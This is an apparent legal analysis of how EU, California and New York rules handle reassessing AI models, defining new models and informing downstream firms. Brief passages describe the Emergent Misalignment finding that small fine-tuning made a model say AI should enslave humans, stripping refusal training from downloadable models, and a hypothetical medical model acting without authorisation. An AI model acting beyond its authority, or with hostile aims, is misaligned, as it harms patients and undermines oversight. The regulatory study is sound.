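The rule for deliberate changes is much stricter. If the company wants to give its model a web browser, and the change is large enough to require an update, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before releasing it. The difference is understandable, because a company chooses when to release a change but not when evidence appears. Still, customers can keep using a model whose assessment has turned out to be wrong, even though they must wait for the company to assess an improvement before they can use it.

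Reading the rule for deliberate changes too literally could also delay safety fixes. Training the model to refuse more biology questions is a deliberate change, so the company might conclude that it cannot release the safer version until all the paperwork is complete. The better reading is that the study triggered the update and the new training is part of the response. The company can then release the fix promptly and complete the report within a reasonable time.

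Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of a "confirmed" update. The glossary defines this as an update that has received the approvals required under the provider's governance procedures. The Code does not require the provider to tell the AI Office when it first reads the study, when it begins a reassessment or when its own tests confirm the finding. A serious incident would have to be reported separately and sooner, but the study describes none.

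A company could try to gain time by leaving a finished draft with a committee for two months. This would not breach the five-day rule, but the delay would count against the company under Measure 7.6, because an update is hardly complete until the people responsible have approved it. The AI Office could ask for the company's records of when it learned of the study and what it did in the meantime.

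The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report contains the revised justification, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators who took part, subject to confidentiality. A changelog must give the version number, the date, and how and why the provider updated the report. An entry reading "revised biology evaluations" would leave out the reason, so the company should mention the university study. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval to keep the model on the market.

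### The 15-day delay

A provider may give the AI Office a Model Report, or an update to one, up to 15 business days late to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model". It may do so only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, an account of how the provider reached its decision, and any material changes in the wider landscape of systemic risk. It need not include the test results, so the AI Office cannot yet check much of the evidence for those reasons.

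The delay exists to help with launches, so it probably does not give a provider three extra weeks to update its report when new evidence emerges about a model already on the market. The wording may mention updates because the Code lets a provider cover several related models in one Model Report, so launching a new model could mean updating an existing report.

### The six-monthly update

A provider must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. Under Measure 1.2, this routine update requires a full assessment too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from an organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets the rule in the same way. There are three exceptions, and any one of them is enough:

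- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the provider last gave the AI Office its report or an update.
- The provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The first exception depends on whether the model has changed, not on whether anyone has learned more about it. If the university group used ordinary tools that were available in January, the model could already do in January what it can do now. The company measured the model's capabilities wrongly, but they have not changed. The group's finding therefore does not oblige the company to provide a six-monthly update, and neither would further critical studies.

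The company must still reassess an unchanged model if the study materially undermines its justification. But if the company wrongly dismisses the study, the mistake may stand until a stronger study appears or someone gets hurt. If the company keeps changing the model, it must reopen the assessment within six months even if it dismissed the study.

A provider may find it hard to rely on this exception for long, because companies often give their leading models new tools or further training. But once a company releases a better model, the older one may no longer be among its most capable, in which case the six-monthly rule stops applying to it, even if many customers still use it.

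### Reviewing the safety framework

A faulty assessment may indicate a problem with the signatory's safety framework. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the signatory's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined.

The university study probably gives the company such grounds. Either the company did not follow its framework, which called for stronger tests than it ran, or the framework was inadequate because it allowed weak tests. The company could avoid both conclusions only by showing that its tests were state of the art in January and that testing methods have since improved. That may be true of new prompting techniques, but it is hard to believe of basic tools.

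The framework assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company checks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, as it develops and sells them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it records each departure from the framework since the last assessment, explains why it happened, and plans how to prevent more. The company must then update the framework as appropriate without undue delay and include a changelog like the one for Model Reports. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version.

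The Code has no equivalent deadline for handing over the framework assessment itself. If the company concludes that its policy was sound and changes nothing, the AI Office will not automatically learn of the review.

### The dispute over fixed dates

Industry objected to fixed reporting dates while the experts were drafting the Code. The draft of December 2024 required companies to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* called this requirement "not risk-based" and predicted that it would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. The paper is unsigned, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of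 lobbying, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft's paper proposed that companies should report when they change their frameworks, and should update their Model Reports when there are "major shifts in a model's risk profile". Another unsigned submission, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that six-monthly reports keep essential staff away from core business. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German industry federation BDI, objected more generally to costly reporting.

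The final Code partly meets these objections. It makes the framework assessment yearly and keeps the six-monthly Model Report, but a provider can skip the report if the model hasn't changed. The chairs wrote that they had taken in feedback from providers and made difficult trade-offs, though it is unclear how much any one submission contributed.

The argument for fixed dates starts with the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes. They require providers to assess each model continuously throughout its life, and suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals" and before key decisions. Fixed dates also limit the provider's discretion. Under Microsoft's proposal, a company would decide both whether the risk had changed and whether the change was major, and it would have a financial interest in answering no. Regular reviews can also catch evidence that builds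 up slowly, such as ten modest studies that undermine a justification only when considered together.

Microsoft's objection is persuasive where nothing relevant has happened, since a long report that repeats the last one helps nobody. It is much weaker against a short statement every six months in which the provider confirms that it has looked for new evidence and explains why what it found does not matter. The Code does not require such a statement for an unchanged model, but writing one would take little work and would give the AI Office something to question.

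### One model from release to reassessment

The dates below show how the rules would apply to the example model, assuming its provider has signed the Code and acts fairly promptly.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | The company places the model on the EU market and has given the AI Office its Model Report | Measure 7.7 |
| 12 July 2026 | A six-monthly update would fall due, but the model has not changed | Measure 7.6, first exception |
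| 7 September 2026 | The university publishes its study and the company's safety team reads it; the "reasonable amount of time" begins | Measure 7.6 |
| 11 September 2026 | A quick test gives the same result, and the company restricts biology questions | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 |
| 14 September to 9 October 2026 | The company and outside evaluators spend 20 business days repeating the doubtful tests | Measure 1.2 and Appendix 3 |
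| 9 October 2026 | The company decides that the risk is unacceptable without stronger safeguards | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 |
| 12 October to 6 November 2026 | The company adds refusal training and filters, assesses the risks again and finds them acceptable | Measure 4.2 |
| 20 November 2026 | The company's risk committee approves the updated Model Report | Glossary, "confirmed" |
| 27 November 2026 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the update | Measure 7.7 |
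| 12 January 2027 | Last day for the framework assessment, if the study has not already prompted one | Measure 1.3 |
| 27 May 2027 | Next six-monthly update, counted from the last one, if no exception applies | Measure 7.6 |

The AI Office gets the company's account of the problem 81 days after the safety team read the study. Nobody has been especially slow. The two rounds of testing took 40 business days, and the company took another two weeks to write up the results and approve the report. The AI Office may have read the study itself in September, but the Code would not have required the company to tell it that the findings were correct.

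If the committee met on 18 December instead, the AI Office might not see the report until the end of the year. The company would still meet the five-day deadline, and the dispute would be over whether a delay of more than three months was reasonable. The delay would be hard to justify if the model had stayed fully available, but easier to defend if the company had kept the September restrictions in place throughout.

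The last row depends on which safeguards the company used. Refusal training changes what the model tends to do, so the company probably cannot claim in May that the model's propensities have stayed the same. If it had used only an external filter, it would have a better argument for skipping the update.

### Models judged safe by comparison

Evidence about one model can also affect the assessment of another. The Code lets a provider apply lighter requirements to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must have no materially different scenario for harm and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that add no material risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

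In return, the provider does not have to obtain independent external evaluations or give outside researchers free access. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. Relying on its beliefs about the old model can therefore leave the provider with less information about the new one.

The reference model can be either one that has completed the full assessment process or one that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. To use an older model, the provider must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The AI Act's duties do not yet apply to many of these older models, so a provider may be relying on a model that it has never assessed under the Code and is not obliged to monitor.

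If a reference model loses its status and the provider cannot find another, the provider has six months from the loss to complete all the parts of the newer model's assessment that it left out. Suppose the company released a smaller model in May 2026 and judged it safe by comparison with the January model. On 11 September, the quick test gives the company reasonable grounds to believe that the January model's risks are unacceptable. The January model probably loses its reference status that day, not on 9 October when the company formally decides, which would make the deadline for the smaller model 11 March 2027.

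Six months is a long time if the smaller model has the same problem. But the provider may have to act sooner under the general rule, because it must justify the comparison in the smaller model's Model Report, and that justification no longer holds. The Code does not state how the two deadlines fit together. A sensible reading is that the provider has six months to complete the omitted work, but must respond within a reasonable time to any sign that the smaller model is itself dangerous.

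Once the company has added safeguards to the January model, it can use that model as a reference for the smaller model again only if the smaller model's own safeguards are good enough to prevent a material increase in risk. This is because the Code treats each version of a model separately in comparisons and counts safeguards among the characteristics to compare.

### What the public learns

A provider that reports to the AI Office does not always have to inform the public. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provider initially judges what is necessary, and the measure sets no deadline for publication.

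The provider can remove from a summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, and it can keep its framework private if all its models qualify.

The company has good reason to publish a summary after the university study. Doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk, because other developers may have made the same mistake and outside researchers could check whether the new safeguards work. If the company's earlier summary still contains the claim that the model gave novices no useful help, the company should at least correct it. In that case, it would be a weak objection that the AI Office has the full report and the study is already public.

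Companies that build on the model are entitled to information under Article 53, but the university group is not. The Code does not require the provider to tell researchers whether their work led to a reassessment, so unless the provider publishes a summary, the group may have to repeat its tests to find out whether anything has changed.

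## When does a change turn a released model into a new one in law?

Releasing a new model triggers duties that don't apply to keeping an old one on sale. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, and a signatory of the Code must prepare a Model Report. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report. These duties begin again if an update counts as a new model. Otherwise, the company may have to revise an existing document, or it may have no new duty. The version number doesn't determine whether an update counts as a new model, since companies choose it for marketing reasons.

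### The EU's view of a model's life

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, when the developer builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that later training by the original provider never produces a new model, however much computation it takes.

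Suppose the company in the earlier example trains its January model further so that it can work unattended for hours. Under EU law, it is still the same model. The company does not have to notify the Commission again, but its existing duties continue. These include the Code's rule that a signatory must finish any required update to the Model Report before releasing the change.

This broad view prevents a provider from escaping a model's history by renaming it. The drawback is that updated versions of older models also seem to get extra time to comply. The guidelines apply the transitional period for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to "such models throughout their entire lifecycle". If a company released a model in June 2025 and a much more capable version in March 2026, built on the same pre-training run, both apparently have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that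 started a new pre-training run and released the result in March 2026 had to comply at once, even if its model was weaker.

Later training can still bring heavier duties, because its computation is added to the model's total. A model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If its provider uses another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should therefore track the computation they use throughout the model's life.

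A similar rule covers providers that have persuaded the Commission to exempt a model above the threshold. They must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. New evidence can therefore reopen the classification of a model that nobody has altered.

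The guidelines are less clear about models derived from other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model to imitate another, often a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, but gives no specific rule for it. The computation used to train the larger model also doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. A distilled model could therefore acquire many of the abilities of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and still have a total below 10^25, although the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk.

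The Commission dated these guidelines 18 July 2025 and promised to review them as practice develops. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the same subject. That date may be a mistake for 2025 or refer to a revised version. The rules and figures given here come from the 2025 text.

### When another company becomes the provider

Different rules apply when someone other than the provider changes the model. Under the AI Act's recitals, modifying or fine-tuning a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation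 used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold at which a firm that modifies it becomes its provider is 2 × 10^25 operations. A software firm that fine-tunes this model with 5 × 10^23 operations uses one fortieth of the threshold, so it does not become the model's provider.

The guidelines also give an approximate formula for many language models, which shows how much training this involves:

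C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of *parameters* (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of *tokens* (the fragments of text on which the model trains). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. The software firm's fine-tuning would correspond to about 170 billion tokens, which is already a very large project. The firm would need nearly 7 trillion tokens, a third of the original data, to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative test because the same amount of extra data requires more computation on a larger model.

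The firm must also count the computation for some of its other work. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out testing, red-teaming and experiments whose results it throws away. Under the guidelines, the firm may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30%.

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If a firm modifying the model cannot reasonably be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

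The fine-tuning in the example is also below the fallback line, but a larger project might not be. If the firm used 5 × 10^24 operations, it would exceed the fallback line, which applies when the size of the original model is unknown, but would be well below the line that applies when the size is known. The firm therefore has good reason to ask the provider for the figure or make a defensible estimate of its own.

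A firm that modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the threshold becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. The guidelines do not clearly limit the assessment of systemic risk in the same way, and doing so would be difficult because the risk comes from what the whole modified model can do.

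The Commission expected that, at first, few modifications would turn a released model into a new one in law. One reason it gives for putting duties on the modifier is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should often be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and take them into account in its own assessment.

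Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the *weights*, the parameters that make up the model. It can then be unclear who has modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding who counts as the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers in which the Commission similarly considers operational control as well as the degree of modification. If the provider counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third test does not apply.

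### Substantial modification of an AI system

The AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to AI *systems*, the products that companies build around models. Under Article 3(23), as adopted in 2024, it means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

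A system can therefore change its legal status while the model inside it stays the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a system designed for a use that is not high-risk and then repurposed for one that is. An employer might use a general writing assistant to rank job applicants. This could bring the system under the high-risk rules, whose start the EU has postponed, without making the employer the model's provider. Conversely, a model's provider cannot avoid reassessing systemic risk by showing that no system has undergone a substantial modification.

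### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

In California, further training of an old model can be enough to require a new transparency report, because the state has no equivalent of the EU's single lifecycle. *SB 53* (2025) leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks what counts as "substantially modified". Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain their test.

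SB 53 does not direct any agency to define a substantial modification. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A court might look to AB 2013, California's earlier law on disclosing training data, which defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including by retraining or fine-tuning. However, that law covers systems and services rather than models, and SB 53 does not adopt its definition.

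SB 53 leaves unclear whether a change outside the weights modifies the model. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the instructions and tools that a developer supplies with it. But it also describes deployment as making a model available for, among other things, "combination with other software", which suggests that the model is separate from the software around it. On that reading, a new web browser or filter would not modify the model.

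The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's framework under SB 53, contains no explicit test for a substantial modification. The closest passage covers updates to Model Reports, which the framework equates with California's transparency reports. Possible grounds for an update include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. But OpenAI limits this commitment to models subject to the EU AI Act. It is unclear whether the company applies the same test in California, although SB 53 requires the framework to explain this. When Anthropic announced its own SB 53 framework, it proposed that federal law should require developers to update their published documentation when they substantially modify a model. The announcement does not define "substantially modify" either.

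New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely, so developers will probably want one test for both states to decide when a changed model counts as new. A developer that adopted a narrow test would publish fewer reports in both states, unless an attorney general or a court rejected the test.

California also differs from the EU in having no one-third rule for outside modifiers. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. The better reading is that the company's own computation must pass that threshold. One could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold qualifies, since the model's total includes its original training run, but then a small firm could become a frontier developer with only a little fine-tuning.

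### Five changes compared

The table below assumes a model above all the thresholds, whose provider has signed the Code. None of the five changes creates a new model in EU law when the original provider makes it, so the second column covers another company making the same change. Because California has no official definition, the last column gives the more likely reading.

| Change | Does another company become an EU provider of the model? | Must the original provider update its Model Report? | Does California require a new transparency report? |
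|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Only above a third of the original computation, as a rule | If new abilities or tendencies undermine the case for accepting the risk | Yes, if the change is large |
| New system prompt | No, on the computation test | Seldom, but possible if behaviour changes a great deal | Probably not |
| New tools | No, on the computation test | If they materially increase what the model can do | Unclear |
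| More computation per answer | No, on the computation test | If it materially raises the model's abilities | Probably not, if the weights are unchanged |
| Removed safeguard | Only if removing it takes enough retraining | Almost certainly, if the case for accepting the risk relied on it | Likely if the safeguard was in the weights; unclear if it was a separate filter |

Post-training is the easiest change to classify because it alters the weights and leaves a record of the computation used. Changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, involves no training. Most new prompts change only the model's tone or the tasks it accepts, but an instruction to pursue its goals without asking for permission could change its propensities. Under the Code, such a change is a possible reason for reassessment.

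The EU's one-third test and the Code's test for reassessment give different results when a model is given tools or extra computation. Suppose a laboratory-software firm lets the model spend twenty times as long on each answer and gives it a program for designing DNA sequences. The firm has done no training, so it does not become the model's provider under the one-third test. If the original provider makes the same changes, it may have to repeat its full risk assessment, because the Code lists both among its examples of changes that can undermine a justification. OpenAI's framework also reflects the fact that a model can become more capable without further training. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques for drawing out abilities may follow.

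Removing a safeguard can raise a model's risk without making it a new model in law. Suppose a provider switches off its biology filter for business customers. The model's weights and abilities stay the same. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can't escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, so removing one doesn't change the model's classification either. But if the provider relied on the filter in its Model Report to show that the risk was acceptable, that argument no longer holds for those customers. In California, the developer might claim that a separate filter was never part of the model and that no new report is due. It would still have to comply with its own framework, in which it may have promised to use the filter.

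At the six-monthly review, OpenAI's framework could lead the company to overlook a change in a model's propensities or affordances. The framework considers an update to the report unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The corresponding exception in the Code also requires propensities and affordances to have stayed the same, so it does not apply after a provider removes refusal training or adds tools. OpenAI separately promises to update the report when the case for accepting a risk has been materially undermined, so the difference between the exceptions should matter only if the company fails to notice that this has happened.

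### Small changes with large effects

A computation test can miss large changes in a model's behaviour, because very little training can cause them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave answers hostile to human interests, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

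If each example contained 300 tokens, the same training on the 500-billion-parameter model described above would take about 5 × 10^18 operations. The one-third threshold for that model is more than three million times higher. The experiment used questions chosen to reveal the effect, so the 20% figure does not describe the model's behavior in ordinary use. But the result still shows that the amount of computation is a poor guide to changes in what a model tends to do. The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and does not claim that it measures propensities.

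A developer can also change a chatbot's behavior without training its model further. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company blamed an update to the bot's instructions, active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

Defenders of the test can reply that it is only meant to help decide which outside companies take on a provider's duties. Those companies need to know the answer before they start work, and they can estimate their computation in advance. If the test depended on behaviour, every small business that fine-tuned a model would have to run expensive evaluations to find out whether it was a provider. The test is also only indicative. The underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, so the AI Office could in principle treat a company that makes a dangerous modification below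 the threshold as a new provider. The Commission's FAQ makes this less likely in practice, because it presents the one-third figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

More importantly, the original provider's duty to reassess does not depend on how much computation fine-tuning uses, so even a tiny amount of fine-tuning can trigger it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. A provider that offers such a service controls the weights, can inspect the training data and can test or block the resulting model, so there is little need to make a second company responsible.

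This is much less reassuring for models that anyone can download. A firm can remove the refusal training on its own computers, using a small fraction of the computation in the one-third test, and then offer the altered model to others. The firm would not normally become the model's provider, and the original provider might not find out. The original provider also cannot recall the copies, so before release it has to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous.

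## What must companies that build on a model be told?

Most companies that build on a model never change it enough to become its provider. They rely on the original provider to tell them how the model behaves, because they cannot see its training or the provider's private test results.

Suppose a firm builds emergency-room software on the January model and sells it to hospitals. The software ranks patients by urgency, orders tests and drafts prescriptions, and the firm has instructed the model never to place an order without a doctor's approval. In tests before release, the provider recorded the model ignoring such limits in one of every 10,000 tasks. In October 2026, longer, more realistic tests put the rate at one in 1,000. If the software performs 5,000 tasks a day and the same rate holds in hospitals, the firm should expect about five unauthorised actions a day instead of one every two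 days.

### The two sets of documents

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep two sets of documents up to date (*Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). Under point (a), they must draw up technical documentation of the model, including "the results of its evaluation", and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Under point (b), they must make information available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.

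Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities. All providers must describe the model's intended tasks, use policy, architecture, size, licence, training data and training process, along with the computing power and energy they used. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and any changes they made through alignment or fine-tuning.

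The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter. It covers the model's intended tasks, use policy, release date, architecture, size, licence, formats and training data. It also covers what a firm needs to connect the model to other software and hardware. It does not include evaluation results, and neither annex expressly mentions newly found risks or behavioural tendencies.

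However, Annex XII is only a minimum. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains, the information must also give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The hospital firm could argue that a tendency to act without permission is a limitation, and that information omitting it is out of date once the provider knows about it. This seems the better reading of Article 53, but the provider could use the Code of Practice to argue that it need not volunteer the finding.

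### What the Code's form leaves out

The Code's Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that signatories can use to record the required information. The form indicates who should receive each item.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Downstream providers, without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Name, versions, release dates, use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Types of AI system that the model does or does not suit | Yes | Yes |
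| Number of parameters | A figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes |
| Software and hardware needed to use the model | No | Yes |
| Training method and the reasons for the main choices | Yes | No |
| Checks for bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Computation and energy used | Yes | No |
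| Evaluation results, newly found risks and behavioural tendencies | No field | No field |

The last row matters less to the AI Office, which receives the confidential Model Report for a model with systemic risk and can request additional information. AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, notes that signatories must also keep detailed internal records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. A national authority checking the hospital software could ask the AI Office to obtain the model's test results for it, but the firm that has to make the software safe has no equivalent way to get them.

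The field for suitable and unsuitable systems is the closest the form comes to a warning. If the provider decided that nobody should let the model place medical orders unsupervised, it could say so there, and the firm would be entitled to see it. But the provider can choose to list only suitable systems, and an entry such as "decision support systems" would still be accurate after the October tests.

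### Updates, old versions and requests

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to update their documentation to reflect "relevant changes in the information contained" in it, including changes that come with a new version of the model. The October finding does not change any information on the form, so the measure, read literally, does not require an update. If the provider retrains the model to respect limits better, it must add the new version to the form but need not explain why it retrained the model. The measure sets no deadline for updates.

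The provider must keep previous versions of the documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. For a model released in January 2026 and withdrawn in 2029, the final rule lets the provider discard its records in 2036, about three years earlier than the draft would have. If a patient is harmed and the case reaches court, those records may be the best evidence of what the provider told the firm. Measure 1.3 therefore requires signatories to check the records' quality and protect them against unintended alteration.

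Downstream providers can ask for more than the form contains. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must supply additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The signatory must respond within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances. It must also publish contact details for such requests. Google, for example, has a web page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. Google describes it as a place for inquiries about information in the form, although Measure 1.2 lets downstream providers request more than that.

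A reluctant provider might use the word "and" in Measure 1.2 to claim that it need only supply information that serves both purposes, understanding the model and complying with the Act. The hospital firm has few duties under the Act until the high-risk rules begin, so on that reading the provider could refuse many of the firm's requests. It is more natural to read the measure as covering information that serves either purpose, since a firm has to understand a model's limitations before it can build a safe product.

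A provider can also protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, which probably lets it withhold its test tasks, its training methods or the names of customers who reported problems. It would have a weaker case for withholding the failure rate, even though competitors would like to know it, because the rate is a basic fact about the model's limitations, and a provider that could keep such facts secret would have little left to disclose. Under the chapter's introductory note, recipients must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, so the firm may need the provider's permission before it passes details on to a hospital.

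### What the hospital firm would receive

When the provider finishes its tests in October, the Code does not clearly require it to send the firm anything. If the provider also updated its Model Report because of the finding, it would send the update to the AI Office, and the firm would see at most a public summary.

Suppose the firm's engineers notice on 2 November that the software has ordered two blood tests without approval. They ask the provider how often the model exceeds its authority, on which kinds of task, and whether the rate has changed since release. A provider that has signed the Code should normally answer by 16 November. The firm can then remove the model's access to the ordering system, or add a separate program that blocks any order without a doctor's signature.

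If the engineers had noticed nothing, they would have had no reason to ask. The firm could protect itself by asking every month whether the provider has learned anything new about the model's limitations. The Code does not limit the number of requests, but a provider might object that the question is too broad to identify any necessary information. A contract clause requiring prompt notice would be more reliable, if the firm has enough bargaining power to get one.

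A provider that has not signed the Code isn't bound by the 14-day limit. A company building on that provider's model would have to rely on Article 53 itself, which supports the company's claim to be told without asking but sets no deadline for answering requests.

### Models under an open-source licence

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from both sets of documents. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Firms that build on such a model can inspect and test it themselves, so the paperwork matters less. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

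It also does not apply to models with systemic risk. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model whose weights are published, but they cannot see the results of the provider's tests, and a small firm cannot repeat months of specialist work. The provider cannot recall the copies, so the firms that run them may be the only ones able to add safeguards. The provider may not know who those firms are, so it can meet its duties most easily by publishing the information for downstream providers and any later corrections, as the Code encourages all signatories to consider doing.

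### Why the firm needs to know

The firm has commercial and moral reasons to prevent unauthorised prescriptions. It will also have a legal reason if its software counts as a *high-risk* AI system under the Act. This category includes systems for ranking emergency patients and many AI-based medical devices that need an independent safety assessment under existing law.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The firm can monitor its own software, but rare failures are hard to find. If the model breaks a limit in one of every 1,000 tasks, a trial of 200 tasks has about an 82% chance of showing no failure (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). The model's provider can run hundreds of thousands of tasks and knows which conditions make the failure more common.

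The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Software that falls into both groups would probably have to comply by the earlier date.

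Article 72 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because that chapter contains both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements against which the firm would check its software. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template.

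A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the hospital firm launched its software in 2026, it might have no monitoring duty in 2028. But it would have to watch for changes to the underlying model, since a major one could count as a significant change to its own product and end the exemption.

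The Omnibus strengthened the firm's position in one respect, by amending Article 25(4). That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended version explicitly names suppliers of AI models, includes open-source general-purpose models, and is now enforceable by fines. Because monitoring lasts as long as the system is in use, the firm has a good argument that the agreement must also cover findings made after the sale. But the paragraph does not state this, and it applies only once the other high-risk rules do. The Commission can also limit it for medical devices if existing law protects people equally well.

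The same law is more explicit about companies that turn someone else's finished AI *system* into a high-risk one. The original provider must generally inform such a company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This rule would help a firm that adapted a ready-made chatbot for emergency triage, but not one that built the same product directly on the *model*. The difference is hard to justify, since both firms need to know the same things about how the product might fail.

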